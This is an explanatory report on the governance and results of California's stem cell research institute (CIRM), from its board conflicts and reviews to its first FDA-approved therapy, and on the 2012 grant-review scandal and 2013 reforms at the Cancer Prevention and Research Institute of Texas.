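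CIRM's leaders later cited the result of the controller's review as proof that the institute's safeguards worked, but the controller's staff had checked only whether CIRM followed its own rules. They left Reed's letter, which fell within the review period, to the ethics agency, and did not consider whether the board should have had different members.

The Little Hoover Commission did. Senators Kuehl and Runner had requested its study in 2008. The commissioners found CIRM's method of awarding grants largely defensible, but saw the constant recusals as a sign of a "structural defect" in the board. They approved the report by 8 votes to 1. CIRM's board replied to each recommendation, as Klein and Torres (2010), in *Little Hoover Commission Report on CIRM*, explained:

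| Recommendation | Board's response |
|---|---|
| Cut the board from 29 members to 15, four of them independent | Opposed |
| Shorten terms from six or eight years to four | Opposed |
| Let the governor appoint 11 of the 15 members | Opposed |
| Let the board choose its chair from among its members | Opposed |
| Name all applicants in one trial round | Rejected |
| Have the controller's oversight committee review CIRM's performance | Rejected |
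| Record members' votes and recusals in the minutes | Accepted |
| Ask reviewers if they would accept public financial disclosure | Accepted |

After a poll of its reviewers, CIRM concluded that it could lose many of them if it published their financial disclosure forms, so it kept the forms private but let state auditors inspect them.

CIRM's board commissioned the fourth review itself. Thirteen experts convened by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the federal government on health, spent about 14 months reviewing CIRM's science, finances and governance. In their December 2012 report, they praised CIRM's research portfolio and said its stable funding had encouraged long-term investment. But according to Harrison, they told CIRM to address the "inherent conflicts of interest" of members whose institutions received its money. They also suggested changing the conflict policies and the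 review of applications, and having a single scientific advisory board with most of its members from outside California.

Both reviews that considered the board's makeup objected to it. CIRM's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report* (2025) states that the institute's latest performance audit, completed in 2024, had no significant findings. These audits take place every three years and, like the controller's review, mainly check whether CIRM follows its policies.

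### CIRM's defense and the 2013 changes

CIRM argued that it needed insiders because few other people had run large research programs or guided a treatment through federal approval. Klein said he had modeled the large board on the 26-member Board of Regents of the University of California. Trounson told the Little Hoover Commission that the board's size and variety prevented any one group from taking over. He had led Australia's stem cell agency, where seven directors pushed to turn it into a private company within ten years. After he left, the agency fired its chief executive and the whole board resigned.

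This is a better argument for letting insiders set strategy than for letting them vote on individual grants, because the 15 outside scientists already provided the expertise to judge applications and had no California employer to protect.

CIRM refused to name unsuccessful applicants, arguing that publicity could harm scientists' careers and make it harder for companies to raise money. But Connecticut's stem cell program did name them, and officials there told the commission that no institution had withdrawn an application as a result.

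The commission wanted legislators to restructure the board without another popular vote. Any such change had to meet the 70 percent rule and further the purposes of CIRM's grant programs. Harrison advised that a smaller board, shorter terms and more power for the governor would not further those purposes, because voters had deliberately chosen a large board that no single politician controlled. The commission disagreed, but the state's lawyers told it that courts had given no clear guidance. Even a bill with 70 percent support could have faced a court challenge, and CIRM opposed the restructuring from the start.

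Legislators never cut the board to 15 members or gave the governor most of the appointments. In 2020, voters increased the board to 35 members.

The board could change its own voting practice without a new law. After the Institute of Medicine's report, Jonathan Thomas, who had succeeded Klein as chair, proposed a compromise. Starting in 2013, the 13 members from universities and research institutes stopped voting on grant applications but kept their seats and their votes on other matters. That left at most 16 of the 29 members to decide on any grant.

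This went further than the old recusal rule, under which deans stepped aside only for applications in which they had an interest. University executives could no longer trade votes on grants, but they could still help set the strategy and budgets that determined which kinds of research CIRM would fund. Their expertise was most useful for those decisions, which were also open to a subtler bias.

### The Fanconi decision of 2026

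On September 24, 2026, the board rejected a clinical trial that its reviewers had scored 90 out of 100. Stanford, working with the University of California, San Francisco, had asked for $12 million to test the first in-womb treatment for Fanconi anemia, a very rare disease that causes organ defects and cancer. Half of patients die by about 33. Only 11 of the board's 35 members could vote, because of conflicts of interest and the procedures designed to avoid them. They voted 9 to 1, with one abstention, to follow the staff's recommendation to reject the trial (Jensen, 2026, *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*).

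The staff doubted that the researchers could find enough patients on schedule, and thought the trial would not reduce the risks enough for anyone to continue the work after CIRM's money ran out. They did not dispute the quality of the science. They also cited lessons from CIRM's earlier spending on Fanconi anemia and on transplants in the womb.

The dispute was about how much discretion the board should use, and nobody accused the members who voted of a conflict of interest. Proposition 71 gave the board the final decision, but the board had rarely rejected anything its reviewers strongly recommended. Thomas, by now CIRM's chief executive, told members that "this is a new era" in which staff would advise them on more than scientific merit.

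The new approach had been contentious for months. *A California Question* (Jensen, 2026) reported that scientists had complained that CIRM was pushing aside "good science" for its new priorities, and that several directors had sympathized with them in January. CIRM had also begun scoring applications before the full review, because federal funding cuts and freezes had brought it more applicants than its reviewers could handle. The Little Hoover Commission had criticized a similar screening step in 2009 for making the process less open.

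There is a good case for letting the board overrule a high score. Reviewers judge whether a trial is sound, and CIRM expected to have only $1.054 billion left for clinical work, so each award left less for others. However, a test based on how many patients a trial can reach tends to count against very rare diseases. Agnieszka Czechowicz, who led the Stanford proposal, argued that voters had created CIRM for patients who could not wait for traditional funders. She could apply again in late October, but even a successful application would bring no money until well into 2027.

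## Medical, scientific and economic results of California's stem cell funding

During the 2004 campaign for Proposition 71, supporters told voters that the research could lead to treatments for conditions affecting half the families in California, according to Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy*. The Center for Genetics and Society recalled that they also suggested it could cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer. In December 2025, CIRM gave the state's finance department a broader list of hoped-for benefits: California would lead the field, its economy would grow, cures would save money by replacing long-term treatment, and low-income residents would have access to the new therapies.

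CIRM has done more to build up research in California than to cure common diseases. In March 2026, more than 21 years after the vote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the first time approved a therapy that CIRM had helped to fund. It treats an immune disorder with only about 450 reported cases.

### Grants, trials and training

CIRM had made $5.03 billion in awards by March 31, 2026, according to *FY 26-27 Research Budget* (Lewis, 2026), a presentation to the board by CIRM's vice president for operations. The figures below for patients and trainees come from CIRM's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the number of trials from Capitol Weekly, and the number of buildings from the Center for Genetics and Society.

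| Measure | Total | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Awards approved | $5.03 billion | March 2026 |
| Money paid out | $3.62 billion | December 2025 |
| Clinical trials supported | 119 | March 2026 |
| Patients enrolled in those trials | More than 4,300 | June 2025 |
| Students, interns and fellows | More than 4,600 | June 2025 |
| Research buildings | About 12 | Before 2020 |

CIRM has published conflicting totals for its awards. Its annual report gives $4.6 billion as of June 2025, but six months later CIRM told the finance department that it had approved about $4.22 billion. The $4.6 billion figure fits Lewis's total better, since CIRM committed another $373 million in the 2025–26 budget year. The $4.22 billion figure may leave out awards that CIRM later cancelled or reduced.

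Most of these totals measure activity. A trial counts even if the treatment doesn't work or CIRM paid for only one of the hospitals involved. By June 2025 CIRM had supported 116 trials, averaging about 37 patients each. Trials of that size can pick up common side effects but often can't prove that a treatment works unless the effect is large.

CIRM also pays for facilities that many researchers share. It has spent more than $48 million on 11 laboratories where scientists can use stem cell lines and equipment, and it supports a network of nine medical centers that run trials. In 2022 one of these centers, City of Hope, announced that Paul Edmonds was in remission from both HIV and leukemia after a stem cell transplant. The network had helped with ethics approval, donor coordination and blood tests, which a count of approved therapies would not include.

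The training programs range from summer internships for high school students to fellowships for doctors. In March 2026, former students from Solano Community College told the board that their training had led to jobs at a cell-manufacturing facility at the University of California, Davis (CIRM, 2026). The number of trainees doesn't show how many others found similar jobs, or how many would have become scientists anyway.

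Researchers had published roughly 2,000 papers with CIRM funding while the agency was still spending its first $3 billion. Many of them already worked at leading universities and would have published something without CIRM, so studies that compare California's output with other states' are more informative than a count of papers.

In June 2026 the board approved a research budget of $662 million for 2026–27, which CIRM (2026) described as the largest annual investment in its history. Lewis's presentation gives the breakdown:

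| $ million | 2025–26 budget | Expected awards, 2025–26 | 2026–27 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 135.0 | 94.9 | 160.0 |
| Preclinical development | 160.0 | 158.1 | 146.0 |
| Early research | 158.2 | 153.9 | 136.5 |
| Education | 1.5 | 0.7 | 200.5 |
| Infrastructure | 51.0 | 27.0 | 19.0 |
| Total | 505.7 | 434.5 | 662.0 |

Education accounts for the whole budget increase. Excluding education, the budget fell from $504.2 million to $461.5 million, although the amount for clinical trials rose. CIRM may also spend less than it budgeted. In 2025–26, it expected its clinical trial awards to total 30 percent less than budgeted.

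### The first approved therapy

Children with leukocyte adhesion deficiency type I (LAD-I) inherit two faulty copies of the ITGB2 gene. This gene encodes CD18, a protein that white blood cells need to stick to blood vessel walls and move into infected tissue. The children therefore get repeated bacterial and fungal infections, and those with the severe form often die young. A bone marrow transplant can cure them, but it is dangerous, especially without a matched sibling donor.

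Kresladi, a gene therapy from Rocket Pharmaceuticals of New Jersey, uses the child's own cells instead. Doctors collect blood-forming stem cells from the child's bloodstream, and a laboratory uses a virus that cannot copy itself to insert a working ITGB2 gene. The child then has chemotherapy to clear space in the bone marrow. Doctors return the altered cells in a single infusion. The cells settle in the marrow and produce white blood cells that carry CD18.

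Rocket tested Kresladi on nine children aged from about 10 months to nearly 10 years. Six were treated at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three in London or Madrid. *Lentiviral Gene Therapy for Severe Leukocyte Adhesion Deficiency Type 1* (Booth, Sevilla and colleagues, 2025), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that all nine were still alive at least three and a half years after treatment and that none had needed a transplant.

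That outcome is encouraging, but the FDA's reviewers did not accept it as proof that Kresladi extends life. In *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, Mandal (2026) explains that the trial had no control group, so Rocket compared its results with earlier published cases, in which 39 percent of children with severe LAD-I reached age two without a transplant. That comparison made sense only for the three children who joined the trial before their first birthday, and some of the others were already well past two when they were treated.

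All three of those infants survived, but three patients are too few to rule out luck. If each had a 39 percent chance without Kresladi, all three would survive about 6 percent of the time (0.39 × 0.39 × 0.39). The reviewers put the 95 percent confidence interval for the true survival rate at 29 to 100 percent, which includes Rocket's benchmark. They could not use the data on infections either, because Rocket had changed its definitions during the trial and many records were missing or contradictory.

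The blood tests were much more convincing. Before treatment, seven of the nine children had CD18 levels below 2 percent on their neutrophils, the white blood cells that respond first to many infections. Two years after treatment, the median for all nine was 50 percent and the lowest was 16 percent. In dogs with the same disease, gene therapy that raised CD18 to only 5 to 10 percent had improved survival and protected them from infection for years. LAD-I has a single known cause, so correcting it should help the children, and I would be surprised if the survival benefit were not real.

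The FDA therefore granted accelerated approval, which rests on a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit for patients. Rocket must now confirm the benefit in further studies, and the FDA can withdraw approval if Rocket does not. The company must also follow patients for at least 15 years, because the inserted gene could in theory cause cancer. None of the nine children had developed cancer, and most of their side effects came from the chemotherapy or the disease itself.

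CIRM contributed $5,867,085 for the UCLA site, according to its *First therapy funded by California taxpayer dollars is approved* (2026). That is a little under $1 million for each child treated there. CIRM made the award in 2019, but Rocket had already asked the FDA in October 2018 for permission to start human trials, so the therapy was past laboratory research when CIRM began to fund it. The approval is good evidence that CIRM can help a promising trial finish, but much weaker evidence for its spending on early research. Kresladi contains no embryonic stem cells, so the federal limits that prompted Proposition 71 would not have applied to it.

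Few Californians will need the treatment. According to Xtalks, a life sciences publisher, about 25 children a year are born with LAD-I in the United States, and two thirds of them have the severe form. California's share would be about two severe cases a year. UCLA Health's *Gene therapy restores immune function and extends lives of children* gives a rate of one person in a million, which suggests even fewer.

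Rocket planned to start enrolling patients at a few specialized hospitals in late 2026 and had not announced a price when the drug was approved, according to Fierce Pharma's *Rocket plots measured trajectory for new gene therapy Kresladi*. Capitol Weekly expected the price to be millions of dollars. CIRM requires companies to provide access for Californians who have no other way to get a therapy it funded. Under Rocket Pharmaceuticals' *CIRM Access and Affordability Plan for KRESLADI* (2026), the company would give the drug free to uninsured children who are legal residents, whose household income is below three times the federal poverty level, and whose families cannot get coverage from any private or government program. Few families are likely to meet all these conditions, since Medi-Cal, the state's health program for people on low incomes, covers many poor children. Families that do would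 still need someone else to pay the hospital fees. CIRM was taking public comments on the proposal until September 8, 2026 (*Public Comment for Rocket Pharmaceuticals Kresladi Access Plan*, CIRM, 2026).

Along with the approval, the FDA gave Rocket a voucher for faster review of another drug. Rocket can sell the voucher and may earn more from it than from patients. Capitol Weekly reported that Rocket expected to sell it for $200 million to $300 million, at least 34 times CIRM's award, and to spend the money on its other gene therapies. CIRM has awarded $6.8 million to two of those projects, according to its *Rocket Pharmaceuticals, Inc*.

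### A rejected therapy and three still unapproved

In March 2026 CIRM hoped for a second approval within months. It had put $3.4 million into deramiocel, a cell therapy from Capricor Therapeutics of San Diego for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually destroys muscle, including the heart. The FDA had turned deramiocel down in 2025. In July 2026 a panel of outside experts concluded that Capricor had not proved a benefit for patients' hearts (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*).

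The FDA rejected deramiocel again in November. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" in its main study. The agency said there had been breaches of blinding, the practice of hiding from patients and researchers who is getting the real treatment. It also objected to changes Capricor had made to its statistical plan after the fact. Either problem can make a useless treatment look effective, since people who know who got the drug may judge its effects more favorably, and a company that changes its analysis late can choose the measure that makes the treatment look best.

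Capricor disputes the FDA's account, and its chief executive, Linda Marbán, said the company would pursue every available path to approval. *A Letter That Never Arrived* (Corbit, 2026) describes the dispute. The rejection doesn't prove that deramiocel is useless. The $3.4 million loss is small by CIRM's standards, and a research funder that never backed a failure would probably be taking too few risks.

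Even good results can take years to lead to an approved product. Donald Kohn, who ran the Kresladi trial at UCLA, has received $69.2 million from CIRM for work on other genetic diseases, including "bubble baby" disease, in which children are born without a working immune system. *Autologous Ex Vivo Lentiviral Gene Therapy for Adenosine Deaminase Deficiency* (Kohn, Booth and Shaw, 2021) reported on a gene therapy for one form of the disease. That therapy had still not been approved five years later, when Kresladi became CIRM's first approved therapy.

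Two other projects are closer to what voters had in mind in 2004. Neurona Therapeutics injects nerve cells grown from human stem cells into the brains of people whose epilepsy drugs don't work. CIRM has awarded the company $18 million for epilepsy on one side of the brain and another $14 million for epilepsy on both sides. The annual report describes large, lasting reductions in seizures but gives one patient's story rather than figures for the group. Neurona was still planning the larger trial it needs for approval.

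Diana Farmer, a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, operates on fetuses with spina bifida, a birth defect of the spine, and places a patch of stem cells over the injury. The FDA let the trial continue to its next phase after good early safety results. CIRM has paid for this work since before the first human trial, so a success would be better evidence of what its long-term funding achieves than Kresladi is.

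### Jobs and economic output

In its annual report, CIRM credits Proposition 71 with more than 56,000 additional full-time-equivalent jobs in California. Economists usually produce such estimates with an input-output model, which adds up the jobs at each step as money passes from one business to the next. A grant pays a laboratory's staff and suppliers, the suppliers pay their own workers, and all of these people spend their wages in local shops.

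The $3 billion in bonds comes to about $54,000 for each of the 56,000 jobs, less than it usually costs to employ a scientist for a year. The total therefore probably includes many jobs outside the laboratories, or jobs that private and federal money helped to pay for. If each job represents one year's work, and the work was spread evenly over 15 years, about 3,700 people were employed at any one time.

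Impact studies often also report gross output, the total value of all sales. This counts some value more than once. If a laboratory buys a microscope for $100,000 from a company that paid $60,000 for the parts, gross output rises by $160,000, although the economy has produced only a $100,000 microscope.

A bigger problem is that neither figure shows what would have happened without CIRM. California could have borrowed $3 billion for housing or railways, and the same model would have produced an estimate of thousands of jobs there too. Or it could have borrowed nothing, leaving taxpayers more to spend in the years when they would otherwise be repaying the bonds with interest. Some of the scientists CIRM supported would have worked in California on other grants.

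The best economic argument for CIRM is that it brought in people and money from elsewhere. A company that moved to San Diego for a CIRM grant added to California's economy, even if the move hurt another state. To measure this effect, researchers would have to find out which companies, scientists and outside grants would not have come without CIRM, which they can't do by counting all the jobs connected with its spending.

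Savings on health care are even harder to find. Kresladi could spare a few children years of hospital treatment, but its high price may offset much of the saving. No CIRM-funded therapy has been approved for a common and expensive disease such as diabetes.

### The dispute over the 2004 promises

The San Francisco Chronicle's *No on Prop. 14* (2020) called CIRM a "disappointing stem cell experiment" and urged voters to refuse it another $5.5 billion. The editorial board wrote that Californians had approved the first measure "in a fit of hope", although it accepted that science is slow. CIRM had then existed for almost 16 years without an approved therapy.

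The critics are right that the campaign oversold the research. Voters heard about diseases that affect millions of people, but the first approved product will treat perhaps a couple of Californians a year. The research may still have been worth its cost.

CIRM's defenders reply that a new kind of therapy takes 15 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to patients. CIRM approved its first research grants in February 2007, so on that schedule the first therapies would reach patients between 2022 and 2027. CIRM did not fund a clinical trial until 2011. It would have been unreasonable to expect many approvals by 2015 or even 2020.

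Kresladi's approval falls within that period, but it supports the argument only weakly because CIRM joined the project late. Rocket took about seven and a half years to go from requesting a human trial to winning approval. Almost two of those years followed a rejection in June 2024 over manufacturing problems unrelated to whether the treatment worked.

The argument also counts against the way supporters sold Proposition 71. If therapies take 15 to 20 years to develop, a ten-year borrowing plan was bound to run out of money before anyone could judge the results. Voters decided on the second bond in 2020 with no approved therapy to go by. Capitol Weekly expects CIRM's money to run out again in a few years, and by then voters should have a little more evidence.

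CIRM has since set goals that are easier to check. It aims to bring four to seven therapies for rare diseases to an application for FDA approval, and 15 to 20 therapies for diseases affecting Californians into late-stage trials. These goals are more realistic than the promises of 2004, but neither requires approval, so a therapy like deramiocel, which reached the FDA but did not win approval, could count as a success.

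### What a fair test would involve

A fair test would compare CIRM's results with what would probably have happened without it. A good method would be to follow applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. Their proposals should have been of similar quality, so later differences in publications, patents or human trials would mostly be due to the grants. Researchers could also check how many unsuccessful applicants found funding elsewhere. If most did, CIRM was largely replacing money that other funders would have provided.

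CIRM has had plenty of applicants for such a study. In one round in 2025, it funded 24 of 327 applications. Researchers would need to compare applicants by their original scores, since the board has sometimes overruled its reviewers. Approved therapies would be too rare to compare, so the study would have to use earlier steps, such as FDA permission to begin a human trial.

To judge whether CIRM was worth the money, economists would also have to estimate the years of healthy life its therapies add and compare them with the full cost, which Capitol Weekly puts at about $12 billion, including interest. The result would depend heavily on a few therapies still in trials, and would be much better if Neurona's epilepsy treatment worked than if Kresladi remained the main success.

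Nobody appears to have published either kind of study for CIRM. Its regular performance audits don't compare funded researchers with unfunded ones. CIRM has the scores and applications needed for such a comparison, but it has long kept the names of unsuccessful applicants confidential, so outside researchers could not make one without its help.

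## The 2012 grant-review scandal at the Texas cancer institute

CPRIT avoided the most criticized arrangement at California's stem cell institute because employees of organizations it funded could not sit on its board. The scientists who scored applications all came from outside Texas. Even so, by the end of 2012 it had awarded about $56 million without proper review. Its three top executives and dozens of its reviewers had resigned, prosecutors were investigating, and the state's leaders had stopped it from making new grants.

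### How Texas set up the institute

Governor Rick Perry and the cyclist Lance Armstrong, a cancer survivor, led the push for CPRIT. The Texas Legislature sent the constitutional amendment to the ballot in May 2007 by 116 votes to 26 in the House and 24 to 7 in the Senate. About 61 percent of voters approved it that November. The amendment let the state borrow up to $3 billion for cancer research and prevention, and no more than $300 million a year. Grant recipients had to put their own money, equal to half of each award, into the same research.

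CPRIT works out how much it needs and asks the Texas Public Finance Authority, which borrows on behalf of state agencies, to sell the bonds. CPRIT can spend the proceeds only if the legislature appropriates them in its two-year budget, a vote that CIRM does not need.

CPRIT's governing board, the oversight committee, had 11 members. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House each appointed three. The attorney general and the comptroller (the state's chief financial officer) held the other two seats or sent deputies.

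CPRIT's first chief scientific officer was Alfred Gilman, who had shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in medicine. About 100 scientists and doctors from other states scored applications for him. Eight of them formed a Scientific Review Council under Phillip Sharp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another Nobel laureate. The council sent its recommendations to CPRIT's executive director, Bill Gimson, who chose which grants to send to the oversight committee.

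Business projects went through a separate commercialization council, which judged whether a product could succeed in the market. Scientists normally reviewed these projects too. Jerry Cobbs, the chief commercialization officer, presented the projects to the oversight committee.

### The incubator award

In the fall of 2011, CPRIT's business reviewers turned down every proposal for an incubator, a center that helps turn discoveries into companies and products, but they thought Rice University's had merit if Rice could find a partner with drugs in development. Rice partnered with MD Anderson Cancer Center, a University of Texas hospital and research center that, like Rice, is in Houston. About $18 million of the one-year, $20 million award would go to MD Anderson's Institute for Applied Cancer Science. The incubator's co-director, Lynda Chin, was married to MD Anderson's president, Ronald DePinho.

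Goldberg (2012) traced the application's path in *Standard Procedures Discarded in Review Of $20 Million in Texas Funds*, an article in The Cancer Letter, a newsletter about cancer research and policy. MD Anderson's staff emailed a six-and-a-half-page proposal directly to Cobbs instead of using CPRIT's electronic filing system. The commercialization council approved it in less than three weeks.

Three of that council's five members had ties to the project or its leaders. Rice's part of the proposal named two of them, including the chair, and the third sat on the board of a company that Chin and DePinho had founded. The chair did not vote. The company director recused himself but, at Cobbs's invitation, still spoke to the council about the couple's business record. The other member named in Rice's part recused himself from that part but voted on MD Anderson's.

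The oversight committee approved the award in March 2012, although none of Gilman's scientists had reviewed it. CPRIT's rules classed incubators as commercialization, so they did not require that review. Sharp's council accepted that CPRIT had followed the letter of its rules but argued that the project was research. The project named no product candidates, and its stated aims included finding new drug targets and developing chemistry for proteins that existing methods could not reach.

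DePinho replied that the proposal was a business plan and had received four outstanding reviews from people outside Texas. He argued that academic discoveries help patients only after somebody turns them into commercial products. That is true, but Sharp had the better argument, because a plan to sell drugs that nobody has discovered yet depends on the science, and the proposal contained almost no science to judge.

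At the same March meeting, the oversight committee was also supposed to consider seven large research grants, worth nearly $40 million, that the scientists had picked from 40 applications, but Gimson held them back. He told Goldberg that CPRIT could not afford both these grants and $50 million of commercialization projects that the committee was eager to fund, so he had postponed the grants until the next fiscal year.

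Sharp's council gave a different account. It wrote that Gimson had feared opposition from committee members because much of the money would go to the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, where Gilman was an emeritus professor. The reviewers took this as an accusation that they had favored Gilman's colleagues and denied it.

Gilman submitted his resignation on May 8 but stayed until October 12 to argue for the delayed grants at the July meeting and to make sure that scientists already preparing applications would get a proper review. Later in May, MD Anderson asked to resubmit its proposal, and CPRIT rescinded the award before paying any of it.

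### The reviewers resign

All eight members of the Scientific Review Council resigned after Gilman did in October, according to Cossins in *Funding Mishaps Rattle Review Panel*. Many of the scientists who served under them left too. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Texas Cancer Agency Fights Controversy* (2012) cites a count of 33 resignations by the end of the month.

Several of the council's resignation letters were published alongside *MD Anderson's Balance Sheet is Issue No. 1* (Goldberg, 2012). William Kaelin of Harvard wrote that he no longer trusted that scientific quality would win out over "grandiose promises and hucksterism". He had learned that at least two scientists had refused CPRIT's request to reconsider low scores for a commercial project that the business reviewers liked.

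CPRIT answered that it allowed further discussion when scores differed widely, and that reviewers always decided for themselves whether to change their scores. It also said that the oversight committee had approved every grant the reviewers had recommended to it. This did not address the complaint about the seven research grants, which Gimson had kept from the committee in March.

The two sides also disagreed about CPRIT's purpose. In October, Perry, Lieutenant Governor David Dewhurst and House Speaker Joe Straus urged it to deliver new treatments "within three to five years", the Texas Tribune (2012) reported. Developing a drug usually takes a decade or more. Charles Tate, a venture capitalist on the oversight committee, said that the only people who objected to commercialization were those who wanted all the money for research. Gilman and Sharp wrote that commercialization was essential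 but that science had to come first.

The constitutional amendment explicitly allowed CPRIT to pay for developing therapies, so the committee had the right to fund more of that work. But a shift toward commercial projects made scientific review more important, because a company can spend a lot of public money on an unsound idea.

### Peloton and the missing emails

On November 29, 2012, CPRIT disclosed that it had given $11 million to Peloton Therapeutics, a Dallas start-up, though nobody had reviewed the company's application. Peloton, then called Damascus Pharmaceuticals, had won one of CPRIT's first commercial awards in 2010. It was developing research from UT Southwestern and later produced an approved cancer drug.

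CPRIT's staff found the mistake during an internal review. According to the Associated Press (2012), CPRIT said that Cobbs had "improperly included" Peloton in a slate of recommended grants, and that the company had not known about the missing reviews. CPRIT stopped the funding and sent the application for review. Cobbs had already announced his resignation that month.

The incubator had gone through a business review, and its defenders could cite a rule that exempted it from a scientific one. Peloton's award had neither review and no exemption, and for two years neither Gimson nor the oversight committee noticed that the reviews were missing. Gimson took responsibility and said that CPRIT had still been hiring staff and writing its rules at the time.

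Ackerman and Rogers's *CPRIT Chair wants missing emails found* (2012) reported that a new review described the emails about the grant as "currently unavailable". The oversight committee's chairman, Jimmy Mansour, said he would ask for forensic experts to recover them. Two weeks later, on December 21, CPRIT announced that it had given the missing emails to prosecutors. KRWG's *Texas Cancer Center Director Resigns* (2012) reported that the committee accepted Gimson's resignation the same day.

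By then both the attorney general, Greg Abbott, and the Travis County district attorney had opened investigations. Abbott was in an awkward position because he held a seat on the oversight committee. He had never attended a meeting, and the deputy he sent instead had missed the vote on Peloton.

On December 19, Perry, Dewhurst and Straus called for a moratorium on new grants (Texas Tribune (2012)). They did this by letter rather than by law, but CPRIT could hardly refuse, because the three men appointed nine of its 11 overseers, and Dewhurst and Straus presided over the two houses that would soon vote on its budget. The moratorium also put on hold $183 million in grants that the oversight committee had already approved.

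### What the state auditors found

In January 2013, the Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on Grant Management* identified a third failure, the Statewide Clinical Trials Network of Texas (CTNeT). CTNeT had received the largest grant in CPRIT's history.

| Grant | Amount | Failures in the award |
|---|---|---|
| CTNeT | $25.2 million | Poor review score; no record that the Scientific Review Council had recommended it; the organization did not yet exist |
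| Incubator | $20.0 million | No scientific review and no check of finances or patents |
| Peloton | $11.0 million | No scientific or business review and no check of finances or patents |

CPRIT originally awarded the CTNeT grant to MD Anderson in June 2010. CTNeT became a legal entity in August, and CPRIT signed the contract with it in September. The auditors could not determine what had allowed CPRIT to transfer the award. CTNeT's application had scored 4.64 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9. Of the 44 other applications the auditors examined, nine had scored better but received no funding.

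CPRIT then failed to hold CTNeT to its contract. It paid $6.8 million in advance, although the contract allowed only reimbursement. CTNeT owed $12.6 million in matching funds, and CPRIT accepted promises from MD Anderson and Baylor College of Medicine to provide the money, but the network never received it. CPRIT supplied 98 percent of CTNeT's revenue in the network's first year.

The CTNeT grant was a research grant, but it failed in much the same way as the commercial ones. Gilman and Gimson both sat on CTNeT's board, and Gilman and Cobbs had their offices on campuses that received CPRIT grants. These findings make it harder to describe the scandal as a conflict between honest scientists and careless businesspeople.

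CPRIT's other bookkeeping was also poor. It had no invoices, time sheets or similar records for 85 of the 101 reimbursements the auditors tested. In a sample of 20 grants, 12 annual progress reports were missing. CPRIT had done none of its planned financial checks on 487 grants worth about $683 million. MD Anderson, UT Southwestern and Baylor had met the matching requirement by counting their other cancer funding, whether or not it supported the funded project.

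The auditors found fewer problems with the scoring of ordinary applications. Of the 218 applications they checked, four had scores that were inconsistent with CPRIT's decision to recommend a grant. The three failed grants made up less than 7 percent of the $836 million CPRIT had awarded by early 2013. Its peer review was sound for most grants, but senior staff could bypass it, and CPRIT did not monitor the money closely enough after making an award.

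### The criminal case

A Travis County grand jury indicted Cobbs in December 2013 for securing the execution of a document by deception, a felony that carried 5 to 99 years in prison. Prosecutors accused him of hiding from Gimson and CPRIT's general counsel that Peloton's application had not gone through review. The grand jury also considered evidence on the incubator and CTNeT but indicted no one over either, according to The Cancer Letter (2013).

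Prosecutors had separately spent months investigating the business interests of oversight committee members and the CPRIT Foundation, a private charity that topped up the salaries of CPRIT's top staff. They read emails and bank records and found no evidence of a crime, as the Texas Tribune's *Former CPRIT Executive Indicted on Charges of Deception* (2013) reported. Their inquiry took longer than planned because Perry had vetoed funding for the unit conducting it. He vetoed the funding after the district attorney refused to resign over a drunk-driving arrest.

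At the trial in August 2015, prosecutors argued that Cobbs had worried about his job and rushed a grant through to catch up with the heads of research and prevention, who had won approval for dozens more. His lawyers admitted that he had failed to get the grant reviewed but called it a mistake by a man six months into a new job. They said his colleagues had never asked about the reviews and that Gilman had also failed to make sure the grant was reviewed. The jury acquitted him on August 25, according to the Texas Tribune's *Former Cancer Agency Official Found Not Guilty* (2015).

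Cobbs was the only state official prosecutors charged, the Associated Press reported in *Jury acquits ex-Texas cancer agency official over $11M grant*. Both sides agreed that nobody had reviewed the award but disagreed about whether Cobbs had meant to deceive anyone, so the acquittal did not vindicate the award.

### Evidence of political favoritism

Newspapers and liberal groups suspected that politicians or their friends had steered the money. According to the Pew article, the Houston Chronicle reported that Tate had ties to MD Anderson and had helped its proposal past the usual reviews, which Tate denied. The Dallas Morning News reported that one of Peloton's top investors was a major donor to Perry and Dewhurst. Perry's office said he had no part in CPRIT's funding decisions.

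The donations are weak evidence because rich Texans often invest in Texas companies and give money to Texas politicians, and nobody showed that the investor had asked for help with the grant. The Cancer Letter, which was very critical of CPRIT, concluded that Peloton had not sought special treatment. Prosecutors considered no charges against the company, and their explanation for Cobbs's behavior did not involve donors.

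The evidence of favoritism is stronger for the incubator. The Cancer Letter argued that DePinho, Chin and leading politicians had "clearly sought to bypass scientific review". The proposal reached reviewers by an unusual route and moved unusually fast, and people with ties to the project took part in judging it. MD Anderson was also well connected in the state. However, CPRIT's rules did treat incubators differently, and many board members sincerely wanted more commercial projects. The evidence suggests that a powerful applicant got easier treatment than an ordinary laboratory would have, but it does not show that anyone paid for this or that a politician ordered it.

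### The 2013 reform law

Senator Jane Nelson, a Republican who chaired the Senate's health committee, wrote the bill to restructure CPRIT. The bill took effect on June 14, 2013. The table draws on its final text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 149*, and on the Texas Tribune's description of the old and new voting rules in *With Moratorium Lifted, CPRIT Looking Ahead* (2013).

| | Before | After |
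|---|---|---|
| Who could put a grant forward | The executive director, who chose the whole slate | A five-member program integration committee, by majority vote |
| Who could block it | The oversight committee, which voted on the slate as a whole | A compliance officer, who checks that each proposal follows the rules; the program integration committee; the oversight committee, which votes on grants individually |
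| What CPRIT had to publish | A yearly report on its grants, spending and plans | Also conflicts of interest, waivers of the conflict rules, and overseers' political donations above $1,000 |
| Overseers' stakes in grant recipients | Up to 5 percent | None, for the member or a spouse |
| Staff offices in grant recipients' buildings | Allowed | Banned |
| Private gifts to raise staff salaries | Allowed | Banned |

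The law also dissolved the old oversight committee. The new one had nine members and excluded the attorney general and the comptroller. Each of the three appointing politicians had to choose at least one doctor or scientist with relevant experience. Members with a conflict of interest had to disclose it at a public meeting, stay out of the discussion and the vote, and give up access to information about the application. The committee could waive the rule in exceptional circumstances, but only by a public vote.

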